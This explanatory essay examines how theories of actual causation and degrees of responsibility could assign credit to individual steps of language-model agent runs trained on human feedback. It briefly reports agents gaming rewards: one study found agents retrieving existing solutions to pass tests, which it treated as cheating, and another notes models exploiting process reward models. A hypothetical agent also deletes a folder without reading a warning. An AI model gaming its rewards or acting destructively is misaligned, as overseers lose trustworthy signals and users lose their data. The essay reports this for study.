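# Actual causation theories as a basis for credit assignment in human feedback

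## What does it mean to credit a step of an agent's run?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each of many decisions contributed to a result. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to Marvin Minsky, who pointed out in 1961 that a vast number of internal decisions lie behind each success. The problem is central to reinforcement learning, where software uses rewards to learn which actions to take. Philosophers have long tried to explain which earlier events caused a particular event, which sounds like much the same problem. Computer scientists have since turned some of the resulting theories of actual causation into exact definitions. People might use these definitions to decide which steps of an AI agent's work deserve praise or blame.

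An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as searching, opening files or running code, and uses the results to choose its next step. A run, also called a trajectory, is the record of those steps, what the agent observed and the outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the length of a run as 10 to more than 100 turns. Runs often contain 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

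### From a rating to a training signal

People often judge such a run as a whole. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, asked users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for a rating of one to five stars each time the agent finished a stretch of work. A stretch could easily run to tens of thousands of tokens, and users rated only about 5% of interactions. Anthropic asks users of its coding agent, Claude Code, a single question about the whole session. Chen and colleagues used the ratings to compare versions of their agent, but other developers train on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company Cursor releases new versions of its coding model to users, observes their responses and combines these into rewards.

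*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes outcome feedback, which gives a single number for a whole run, from step feedback, which gives a number for every step. It treats a person's choice between two whole runs as an extension of outcome feedback.

A common way to train on outcome feedback is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt receives a score. The training signal for an attempt is then

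signal = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose one attempt in four succeeds, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets a signal of about 1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's signal. Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely in the same situation and tokens with a negative signal less likely. As Zhang points out, a wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sound steps after it.

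This crude scheme can still work. The essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains that if training rewards every action that came before a success, good actions still receive more reward on average than bad ones, because the undeserved rewards and penalties tend to cancel over many runs. But the scheme makes the training signal noisy, which is a bigger problem in long runs. Using a rough argument from variance, not a measurement, Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse than in a single-turn task.

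Step feedback needs something to score the steps, usually a process reward model, which learns to rate each step of a solution. A step's training signal can also depend on the scores of later steps. *DeepSeekMath* describes a method in which each token's signal is the sum of the normalized scores of its own step and all later ones. If three steps score +1, −2 and +1, their signals are 0, −1 and +1. Although the first and last steps received the same score, training reinforces the last and neither reinforces nor discourages the first.

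Newer methods combine the two kinds of feedback. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) keeps the outcome signal and adds a term for each step. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) multiplies the outcome signal by a positive weight for each turn, with weights that average one. Because the weights are positive, they can change the size of a turn's signal but not its sign, so training still makes a sound step less likely if its run scored below the group's average.

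Human reactions can also supply something between the two. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team had a model read users' replies to a coding agent and label each round of work as positive, neutral or negative. The data held 535,737 labels on 125,528 runs. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive, since satisfied users tend to move on to their next request without comment. All the tokens in a round share its label, so the labels don't distinguish the steps that helped from those that didn't within a round. Even so, training that favoured the positive rounds and steered away from the negative ones raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, from 54.2% to 59.8%. In ordinary fine-tuning, discarding the negative rounds lowered the average score on three such tests from 41.8% to 37.2%,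 so work that users disliked evidently still contains a good deal worth learning.

Outcome and step feedback each have advantages. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are reliable where a trustworthy checker exists but don't show which steps were useful, whereas a process reward model can be biased, and a model in training can learn to exploit it. In mathematics, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that reward models trained on step labels were better at picking the best of 500 solutions than those trained on outcomes, regardless of the amount of data.

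### Causes in general and causes in particular

Philosophers distinguish type (or general) causation, which relates kinds of events, from token (or actual) causation, which relates particular events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) illustrates the first with the claim that drowsy driving causes crashes, and the second with the claim that the drought caused the famine. ("Token" here does not mean a token of text.) According to *From Type to Token* (2026), regularities across a population support a general claim, while a claim of actual causation depends on what would have happened to that particular event under different conditions.

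A general truth can mislead about a particular case. *Type and Token Causality* gives the example of an agent that pushes a block through a space with obstacles. Any of the obstacles could stop the block, but on a given occasion only those close enough to the block make a difference.

To make "what would have happened" precise, most current work uses a structural causal model, which Halpern (2015) describes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Some of the model's variables depend on factors outside it, and each of the others has an equation that fixes its value from the rest. For example, a build succeeds if the code compiles and the server is up. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value, such as "the server is down", and leaves the other equations alone. To evaluate a counterfactual, we keep the outside factors as they were on the actual occasion,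 make the intervention and work out the result. If the server had been down on Tuesday, Tuesday's build would have failed. The server's being up was therefore a but-for cause of the success, an event without which the outcome would not have happened. Philosophers and computer scientists have devised more elaborate definitions for harder cases, but Halpern stresses that every such verdict is relative to the circumstances and to a model, whose variables someone has to choose.

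Pignatelli and colleagues give the standard definitions of the terms reinforcement learning uses for similar concerns. A policy sets how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation. The return is the total reward from a given point to the end of the run, often with less weight on later rewards. If a person gives one verdict at the end, the return is that verdict. Value is the expected return from a given point if the agent keeps following its policy, so for a task that either succeeds or fails, it is the chance of success. The advantage of a step is the expected return once the agent has taken it, minus the value just before. If an agent succeeds 6 times in 10 from some point, but 9 times in 10 after it opens the right file, opening that file has an advantage of 0.3. Many methods change the policy in proportion to estimates of the advantage, and GRPO's single number per run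 is a very coarse estimate of it.

Value and advantage are forward-looking because they average over many ways a run might continue. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) makes a related distinction between backward-looking responsibility, which concerns what produced an effect that has already occurred, as when engineers debug a failure, and forward-looking responsibility, which concerns how much power an event has over outcomes in general. Human feedback on agents involves both, because a person judges a finished run and training changes future runs.

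### Four things "deserves credit" can mean

Pignatelli and colleagues found broad agreement on an informal notion of credit and very little on how to define it. Much of the trouble is that the phrase "this step deserves credit" can answer at least four questions:

1. Was the step correct?
2. Did it cause this outcome?
3. Did it raise the chance of success?
4. Should training make it more likely in future?

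A step is correct if it meets some standard, such as the rules of arithmetic or the user's instructions, whether or not the final result is right. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) counts errors in the final answer separately from errors in the reasoning, because a model can reach a right answer through wrong steps. It found that outcome feedback was enough to get final answers right, with fewer labels, but that good reasoning required step feedback or something close to it. Correctness also differs from user satisfaction, since people sometimes reject work that did what they asked. The judge in *The Verification Horizon* therefore recorded separately whether the user was pleased and whether the user was being fair.

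Whether a step caused the outcome depends on the particular run. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small task in which the first move alone decides whether the agent gets its reward. After a good first move the reward is certain, so every later move is optimal but none contributes to the reward.

Whether a step raised the chance of success depends on the situation when the agent took it. Suppose an agent saves a copy of a file before a risky edit, and the edit goes well. Saving the copy was correct and improved the odds, because the edit might have gone badly, but the copy played no part in this success.

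The question about training also depends on what the developers want, because a step can make a reward more likely and still be one they don't want repeated. The Qwen Team reviewed software repair runs in which the agent was rewarded for passing a set of tests. When the agent retrieved an existing solution, it passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% across all runs. This is only a correlation, but finding the answer plausibly helps the agent pass. The team treated this retrieval as cheating and set out to suppress it.

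Zhang warns against merging such quantities into an unspecified number called "credit", and adds that even the causal question is incomplete without a baseline to compare the step with. An agent that had not opened the right file might have opened a wrong one, asked the user, or given up, and each comparison yields a different number. Yet Zhang's own survey counts process reward models as a form of credit assignment, although a model that learns to spot incorrect steps measures correctness. One would have to test whether its scores also track what each step contributed, for instance by going back to the same point and trying a different step.

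### A small example

A task with three steps is enough to distinguish the four questions. A user asks an agent for the population density of a town and supplies the area. In step 1 the agent fetches a source for the population. In step 2 it fetches a second source, which has the same figure. In step 3 it calculates the density. A fetch fails if it returns no usable figure, and if both fail, the agent guesses wrong. The user sees only the final answer and approves it if it is right.

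Write S1, S2 and S3 for the steps, each with the value 1 if it goes right and 0 if it goes wrong, and Y for the outcome, with 1 for success. The equation for the outcome is

Y = (S1 or S2) and S3.

The agent's two fetches each have a 0.5 chance of going right, and its third step has a 0.8 chance, all independently. The run succeeds if at least one fetch and the third step go right. At least one fetch works 75% of the time, so the chance of success at the outset is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. In this run, all three steps went right. Either fetch would have been enough without the other, so this is a case of overdetermination. The baseline for each step is that it goes wrong.

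In the backup version, the agent tries step 2 only if step 1 fails, and step 2 then always works. The equation for S2 now sets it to 1 when S1 is 0, and to 0 otherwise. The other chances stay the same, so the chance of success at the outset is 0.8. In this run, step 1 worked and the agent never tried step 2. Philosophers call this preemption, which means that one event brings about the outcome and a backup would have done so if that event had not occurred.

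The failed version has the same equation and probabilities as the original, but both fetches went wrong. The agent then did correct arithmetic on a wrong guess, and the user rejected the answer.

| Version | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | right | right | right | success |
| Backup | right | not tried | right | success |
| Failed | wrong | wrong | right | failure |

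## Which steps count as causes of the outcome?

The simplest test of causation is the but-for test, which counts a step as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Lawyers use this test, and *Who Broke the System?* (2026) applies a version of it to failed runs of language-model agents, replacing one step with the ideal one and re-running the rest. In the population-density task, step 3 passes the test because the answer would have been wrong if the calculation had gone wrong.

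Neither fetch passes the but-for test, because the other would have been enough. Similarly, if a motion needs six votes and passes 11–0, nobody's vote is a but-for cause, because the motion would still have passed 10–1 had any one voter changed sides. In the failed version of the task, each failed fetch is a but-for cause of the failure, because either fetch could have rescued the run by working. Anyone who relied on the test would therefore blame both fetches when both fail but credit neither when both work.

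Preemption raises a similar problem. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, although almost everyone would call it the cause. The same thing happens in the backup version of the task, where step 2 would have supplied the figure if step 1 had failed.

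### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential repair in *Causes and Explanations* (2001, posted online in 2013) and tightened it in a longer version of the paper (2005, posted in 2008). In their account, an outcome might depend on its cause only when the other variables are set in a particular way, called a contingency. The bottle's shattering depends on Suzy's throw if we suppose that Billy didn't throw. It is hard to allow this contingency while ruling out the reverse one, in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's throw becomes the cause.

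Every version of the definition has three conditions. Take a candidate cause X = x, which may be one event or several together.

1. **Occurrence.** X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. **Dependence.** The outcome depends on X under a permitted contingency.
3. **Minimality.** No smaller part of X = x meets conditions 1 and 2. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

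The versions differ only in condition 2. In the 2001 version, we sort the model's variables into two groups. Group Z contains X and whatever carries its influence to the outcome, and group W contains the rest. We then look for an alternative value x′ of X and a setting w of W such that:

- (a) with X = x′ and W = w, the outcome does not happen;
- (b) with X = x and W = w, the outcome does happen, even if we also return any of the other variables in Z to their actual values.

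Part (b) rules out contingencies that interfere with the process that actually produced the outcome. To apply it to the bottle, Halpern and Pearl add variables for whether each rock hits. If Billy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters if Suzy throws and stays whole if she doesn't, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If instead Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's throw meets part (a) but not part (b). Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle, and when we set the variable for his rock hitting back to its actual value, the bottle stays whole even though he throws.

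This version counts too many steps as causes. Suppose an agent writes a script, never runs it, and solves the task by another method. The task succeeds if the agent wrote and ran the script, or if the other method worked. If we suppose that the agent ran the script and the other method failed, success depends on writing the script, so the definition counts writing it as a cause of the actual success. Halpern discusses an example with the same structure, in which one person loads a gun and another never fires it. The 2005 version fixes this by requiring part (b) to hold even if we apply only some of the setting w. If the other method fails and the agent still doesn't run the script, the task fails, so writing the script is no longer a cause.

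Halpern's modified definition, from 2015, is simpler. The outcome must fail to happen when X = x′ and some set W of other variables is frozen, but only at the values it actually had. Part (b) is then unnecessary, because with both X and W at their actual values, nothing has changed and the outcome still happens. Suzy's throw is a cause because, if we freeze the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle still breaks without it, whichever facts we freeze. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) acknowledges that freezing variables looks somewhat ad hoc at first, but notes that it lets us isolate influence along one path by fixing everything off that path.

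All the definitions agree about but-for causes, so step 3 is a cause under every one. They disagree about the two fetches in the original version of the task. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, each fetch is a cause, since we can suppose that the other failed. Under the modified definition, we can't suppose that, because the other fetch actually worked. We have to change both fetches to change the outcome, so the pair is the cause and each fetch is only part of it. Likewise, each voter in the 11–0 vote is a cause under the older definitions, but under the modified one, any six voters together are a cause.

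Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in this sense. The modified definition also distinguishes two situations that the older ones treat alike. If both fetches had been necessary, each would have been a cause by itself rather than part of one. This distinction seems useful for assigning credit, though it doesn't settle how to divide the credit within the pair.

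In the backup version, step 1 is a cause under all three definitions. If we hold fixed that the agent didn't try step 2 and suppose that step 1 failed, the run fails. Step 1 therefore gets credit for a success that didn't depend on it.

The modified definition is the strictest of the three. Halpern proves that anything it counts as part of a cause is a cause under both older definitions. It is also easier to check in principle, but checking whether a single event is a cause is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A run with 100 other steps has 2^100 possible choices of which steps to freeze.

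### Agents that respond to events

These definitions need a structural causal model, whereas reinforcement learning usually describes an agent's task with probabilities. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show how to convert one into the other. The process in their title is a standard model of several agents acting in a shared environment, each seeing only part of it. At every time step there are four kinds of variable, and each follows from earlier ones through a fixed function with its own noise term:

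- state = f(previous state, previous actions, noise)
- observation = f(state, noise)
- information state = f(previous information state, previous action, observation, noise)
- action = f(information state, noise)

An information state is what the agent bases its decision on. For a language model, it would be the text available to it when it chooses a step. All the randomness comes from the noise terms, which are the causal model's outside factors. Once we fix them, only one run is possible, so we can intervene to change an action and see what difference it makes. In the running example, the noise term for step 1 might represent whether a website was up that morning.

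The conversion can use different functions that produce the same probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular run, so the choice of functions can change which actions count as causes. An alternative is to keep the model probabilistic, as *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) does. Its definition requires a cause to make its effect more probable than in comparable scenarios without the cause.

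Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that the usual definitions go wrong because they ignore why an agent acted as it did. In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always does so unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Changing only the first action doesn't save the victim, because the assassin would then use the second chance. To prevent the death, we must fix both actions as "don't poison". So if we extend the but-for test to sets of actions, the cause of death is the pair "poisoned the water, then didn't poison it".

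That is odd, since not poisoning the water hardly contributed to the death. The backup version of our task has the same structure. There the pair would be "the first fetch worked, and the agent didn't try the second", so an agent trained on this verdict would get credit for skipping a step it had no reason to take.

Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose a property called counterfactual eligibility. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that step in the counterfactual run. The assassin's second action isn't eligible and belongs in the contingency, because without the first poisoning the assassin would have found clean water.

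Their other example is a problem for the modified definition. A bodyguard puts an antidote in either the victim's water or the victim's wine. The assassin sees which, and poisons the other. In the actual run, the antidote is in the water, the poison is in the wine and the victim dies. If we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there too, the victim survives, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death. Yet the bodyguard could not have saved the victim, because the assassin would have responded to either choice. Triantafyllou and colleagues exclude this verdict with a property called actual cause-witness minimality, which applies the minimality condition to the cause and its contingency together. The assassin's action is a cause on its own, so the bodyguard's choice combined with the assassin's fixed action is not minimal.

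The new definition has both properties. We first find a minimal set of actions whose joint change would have changed the outcome. Within this set, the actions that agents took with the same information in the actual and counterfactual runs form the cause, and the actions for which the information differs form the contingency. Under this definition, the assassin's first poisoning is the cause of death in the repeated-poisoning example, and the assassin's action alone is the cause in the bodyguard example.

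If a single agent remembers everything, any change to an early step changes the information available at every later one. Under the definition, only the earliest step in each minimal set can therefore be the cause. In the original version of our task, if we treat each step as an action, step 1 becomes the cause and step 2 part of the contingency, although the two fetches did the same work. If the agent had launched both fetches at once, without seeing either result, they would be a joint cause again. It is hard to see why credit should depend on whether the agent launched the fetches together or one after the other.

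A logic for histories of actions also favors the earlier fetch. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) defines the main cause as the action that turns the effect from false to true, provided nothing later reverses it. If the effect is "the agent has a correct population figure", step 1 makes it true and step 2 doesn't change that.

Triantafyllou and colleagues measured how often the definitions disagree using a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for prizes. Two agents that followed fixed rules played against two partly random opponents, and the team with the higher combined bid won each prize. For each game length from four to eight rounds, the researchers analyzed 50 games that the agents failed to win, using a search to list the causes of each result.

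With six rounds, the agents took 12 actions in total. In most runs, the but-for test included at least three ineligible actions in causes, and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition included at least two. Under the modified definition, most runs also had at least 13 causes, of which four or more failed minimality. The but-for test always satisfies minimality because it uses no contingencies. Correcting the violations changed the agents' combined responsibility scores, and the largest change was between 50% and 112%, depending on how the scores were calculated.

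These figures measure disagreement but can't show which definition is right, because the two properties are the researchers' own and rest on their judgement of examples like the poisonings. Still, the disagreement is large for a game with simple rules and known policies. Even under the new definition, one 0–0 draw over five rounds had 19 combinations of a cause, an alternative action and a contingency, each a different way the agents could have won.

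### Normality

Judging some cases seems to require more information than any set of equations contains. In one, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, but a bodyguard has put an antidote in it just in case. The victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison, and both conditions hold. This has the same form as two successful fetches, but most people would say the antidote did nothing. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that there must be more to causation than structural equations.

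An agent that saves a copy of a file before a risky edit is in the same position as the bodyguard. The file survives if there is a copy or the edit goes well, and in this case both are true. Saving the copy is a cause of the file's survival under the 2001 definition, and part of a cause under the modified definition.

Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore rank possible situations by how normal they are. A situation can show that something is a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. The antidote would matter only if someone poisoned the coffee, which is arguably less normal than what actually happened, so the antidote doesn't count as a cause.

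The amendment also handles a case in which the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. All three definitions count the antidote as a cause of survival, because the target would die if we held the poisoning fixed and removed the antidote. The amendment excludes that situation as abnormal, since in this story the assassin wouldn't poison coffee that had no antidote in it.

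Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that the amendment fails on their own bodyguard example. The victim survives only in situations where the drink contains both the poison and the antidote, and these are abnormal given the assassin's intentions. Excluding them leaves the death with no cause.

Something similar can happen in our task if we take it as normal for an agent's steps to go right. Any situation in which the original run fails contains a step that went wrong, so it is less normal than the actual run. Strictly applied, the amendment then implies that nothing, including step 3, caused the success. The failed run still has causes, because a situation in which a fetch works is more normal than what happened. Halpern notes that one might not look for a cause of something expected all along. That is sensible for explanation but would be awkward for training, since an agent's most reliable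 steps would get blame when they failed and no credit when they worked.

If normality instead means frequency, the two fetches are unaffected, because each works half the time. Whoever sets the ranking therefore has much influence over the credit.

### Causes as parts of sufficient sets

A rival tradition, which starts from sufficiency, includes the legal scholar Richard Wright's proposal that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). On this definition, the cause belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, expresses this in structural equations and extends it to chains, so that a cause of a cause also counts.

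This approach counts each of the two fetches as a separate cause, and we never have to imagine that a fetch failed. Step 1 is a cause because "step 1 and step 3 went right" is enough for success, and "step 3 went right" is not. The same reasoning applies to step 2, and to step 1 in the backup version.

If step 1 fails in the backup version, the failure leads the agent to try step 2, which leads to success. The failure therefore caused the success under the NESS definition. Beckers considers this kind of verdict unacceptable in the bottle example, where it implies that if Suzy had not thrown, her not throwing would have been a cause of the bottle shattering.

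An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens avoids this by also requiring that the cause make a difference. If the alternative event would also have been a NESS cause of the outcome, the actual event doesn't count. But this rules out too much. In the backup version, a failed step 1 would have led to success through step 2, so the successful step 1 is no longer a cause.

Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition compares the routes to an outcome as well as the outcomes themselves. If step 1 succeeds, it leads directly to the outcome, but if it fails, it leads there only through step 2. The success counts as a cause because it changed how the outcome came about. The failure would not count as a cause, because the direct route it replaced contains no steps that aren't also on the route through step 2.

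In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) also criticises how researchers choose between definitions. They usually collect examples, find one where the current definition gives a strange answer, and devise a new definition to fix it. Beckers argues that this can't produce agreement, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions about them. The paper instead combines six meanings of "sufficient" with two meanings of "necessary", which gives twelve definitions. One of these is equivalent to the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, but none is equivalent to the 2001 or 2005 version, so only the modified version captures the NESS idea that originally motivated Pearl.

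The definition that Beckers recommends differs from the modified definition in how it treats the other variables. Under the modified definition, when we suppose that step 1 failed, step 2 still works, so the outcome stays the same. Under the recommended definition, a set is sufficient only if it guarantees the outcome whatever the other variables do. Steps 1 and 3 guarantee success whether or not step 2 works. If step 1 fails, step 3 no longer guarantees success, so step 1 is a cause by itself.

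Step 3 is a cause of success under every account here, and in the failed version both failed fetches are causes of the failure. The accounts disagree about the other steps:

| Account | Original version: steps 1 and 2 | Backup version: step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test, one step at a time | neither is a cause | not a cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | each is a cause | cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, modified | one joint cause | cause |
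| Triantafyllou and colleagues, agent with full memory | only step 1 is a cause | cause |
| NESS and counterfactual NESS | each is a cause | cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens | each is a cause | not a cause |
| Beckers's 2021 recommendation | each is a cause | cause |

Later work hasn't ended the dispute. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, derives a definition from how people use causal claims to learn and communicate a causal model. The definition gives almost the same verdicts as Beckers's previous one. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that no universal mathematical definition has been found and that some researchers now argue for having several. Having several might be reasonable for credit assignment, but a developer would still have to choose one before scoring a run.

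### Choosing the variables

Critics also point out that the verdicts depend on how someone chose to describe the events. If a developer records both fetches as a single step, "look up the population", that step is a but-for cause of success, since the run fails without it. If the developer records them as two redundant fetches instead, neither is a but-for cause, although the agent did the same things.

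Adding detail to the model can also change which steps count as causes. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started alone, and the same argument applies to the fetches. Suppose the agent uses the first figure and turns to the second only if the first is missing. We add a variable for "the agent relied on the second figure", which is false in the actual run. The modified definition lets us hold that variable at false while supposing that step 1 failed. The run then fails, so step 1 is a cause by itself, and step 2 is no longer part of any cause.

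Halpern and Pearl call this dependence "a feature of our model, not a bug". They think the argument should be about which model better represents what we care about. The added variable supports their reply because it describes something real. A developer could change the population figure in one source and see whether the answer changed. Similarly, in the example of the saved file copy, if we add a variable for "the agent restored the file from the copy", which is false in the actual run, saving the copy is no longer even part of a cause. We don't need a ranking of normality to get that result.

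Other examples are harder to defend in this way. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026), which studies diagrams of how component failures combine, adds a variable that is true exactly when two existing ones are both true. The new model is logically equivalent to the old one, but under the original Halpern–Pearl definition one of the causes no longer counts as a cause. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) finds a similar weakness in a 2025 definition by Holger Andreas and Mario Günther. Adding "C or not C", which is always true, to every equation changes what the definition requires but not how the events are related.

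The range of values a variable can take also affects what counts as a cause. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, the votes for B are not causes of A's victory under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, but they become causes if the ballot also includes a third candidate who receives no votes. These definitions then let us suppose that eight of A's supporters had voted for the third candidate, leaving A with nine votes. If one of B's supporters had also switched, the third candidate would have had nine votes too, and A would only have tied. The modified definition avoids this result because it doesn't let us suppose those eight switches.

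Halpern and Pearl compare choosing a model to arguing a case in court, where both sides can examine the case at length. Training involves thousands of runs, and nobody will debate which variables to use for each one. A developer would need fixed rules for dividing runs into steps, recording which results the agent used, and listing the alternatives to each step. Otherwise, the same step could get different credit under two equally accurate descriptions of the run.

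## Can a cause be given a degree of responsibility?

The definitions so far only sort events into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number from 0 to 1, the degree of responsibility. An event that isn't a cause gets 0, and a cause gets

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of changes we have to make elsewhere before the outcome depends on the event. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five supporters have to switch sides before any single vote decides the result, so each voter gets 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters gets 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result.

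In the original version of the population-density task, success depends on either fetch only if we suppose that the other failed, so steps 1 and 2 get 1/2 each. Success depends on step 3 without any such supposition, so step 3 gets 1. These degrees add up to 2, and those of the six supporters in the 6–5 vote add up to 6, so they are not shares of a fixed total. A developer who wanted to divide a reward of 1 among the steps would have to rescale them first.

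When both fetches fail, each failure is a but-for cause, so each fetch has a degree of responsibility of 1, compared with 1/2 when both succeed. With ten interchangeable sources, each fetch would have a degree of 1/10 when all succeed and still 1 when all fail.

The pattern reverses when every step is necessary. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, consider a plan that fails because nobody performed any of its n required tasks. The n omissions together are the cause, so each gets a degree of responsibility of 1/n. Each of ten fatal mistakes in a run therefore gets a tenth of the responsibility that a single fatal mistake would get. That is reasonable as a measure of what correcting one mistake would have achieved, but it would be an odd reason to penalise each mistake less.

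Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They suggest using the number to measure how well a system tolerates faults, since the failure of a component with degree 1 would change the outcome by itself. On this reading, the 1/2 for each fetch means the agent had a spare, which is little evidence of how well it carried out the fetch. The number also doesn't depend on how many others were equally critical. The only voter in a 1–0 election gets 1, and so does each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election.

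Chockler and Halpern also suggest weighting the variables, so that a cause's degree is its own weight divided by the combined weight of the cause and whatever else has to change. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and either load would be enough to bring it down. The weighted degrees are 0.9 and 0.1, instead of 1/2 each. (In their own example the porch can hold 999 pounds. Each load is then a but-for cause, so both people should get 1, not the 1/2 that Chockler and Halpern state.)

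### When a backup stood ready

In the backup version of the task, success depends on step 1 only if we hold fixed that the agent didn't try step 2. Step 1's degree of responsibility therefore depends on whether holding a fact fixed counts as a change. In Chockler and Halpern's formal definition it doesn't, because N counts only variables that we set to values they didn't actually have. Step 2 keeps its actual value, so N is 0 and step 1's degree is 1.

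Halpern later adapted the degree of responsibility to the modified definition of causation. Under this adapted definition, which Alechina and colleagues use, a cause gets 1/k, where k is the number of events in the cause plus the number of variables we hold fixed. We choose the cause and the fixed variables to make k as small as possible. In the backup version, the cause is one event and we hold one variable fixed, so step 1 gets 1/2. In the original version, the two fetches form a single cause and we hold nothing fixed, so each still gets 1/2.

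| Definition | Original: steps 1, 2, 3 | Backup: steps 1, 2, 3 | Failed: steps 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Halpern's later version | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

Neither version distinguishes all the cases we might care about. The older one treats a step with an idle backup like a step with no backup, and the later one treats it like one of two steps that both did the work.

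Chockler and Halpern are inconsistent about the bottle that Suzy shatters while Billy's rock is on its way. In their introduction, they give Suzy's throw a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Under their formal definition, the degree is 1 if the model records whose rock hit, because we can then hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit. They add that this supposition may be unreasonable, since Billy never misses. If we rule it out, we have to suppose that Billy didn't throw, which is a change from what happened, so Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) also implies a degree below 1, because it reserves 1 for events on which the outcome directly depends.

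Ruling out unreasonable suppositions would have a larger effect on the backup version. The agent always tries the second source if the first one fails, so it is just as unreasonable to suppose that the first fetch failed and the agent didn't try the second. Without that supposition, success doesn't depend on step 1 in any situation, so the step's degree of responsibility is 0. So the step that supplied the figure gets 1, 1/2 or 0, depending on the rules.

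The degree is also hard to compute. Alechina and colleagues show that finding it is NP-complete even when no equation contains a "not" and extra successes therefore can never hurt. It becomes easy if the plan has no redundancy and each step relies on a unique set of earlier ones. But this easy case has no spare fetches, which are the reason for wanting a degree.

### What the agent knew

Computing a degree of responsibility requires knowing everything relevant about what happened, but an agent has to choose its steps without knowing how they will turn out. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the action's average degree of responsibility for the outcome across the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by their probability.

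In Chockler and Halpern's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, but nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought all ten rifles were equally likely to be the live one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The same calculation works for credit. Before a run of the original version of our task, if we assume that step 1 will go right, there is a 0.4 chance that steps 2 and 3 also go right, in which case step 1 gets 1/2. There is also a 0.4 chance that step 2 goes wrong and step 3 goes right, in which case step 1 gets 1. Otherwise the run fails and step 1 gets no credit. The expected degree is 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, slightly more than the 1/2 that step 1 gets in hindsight.

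Someone still has to decide which knowledge to use when assigning blame. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor actually knew, but high given what the doctor should have known from the medical literature. Similarly, if an agent deletes a folder without opening the file that warns against doing so, its blame depends on whether we think it should have read the warning.

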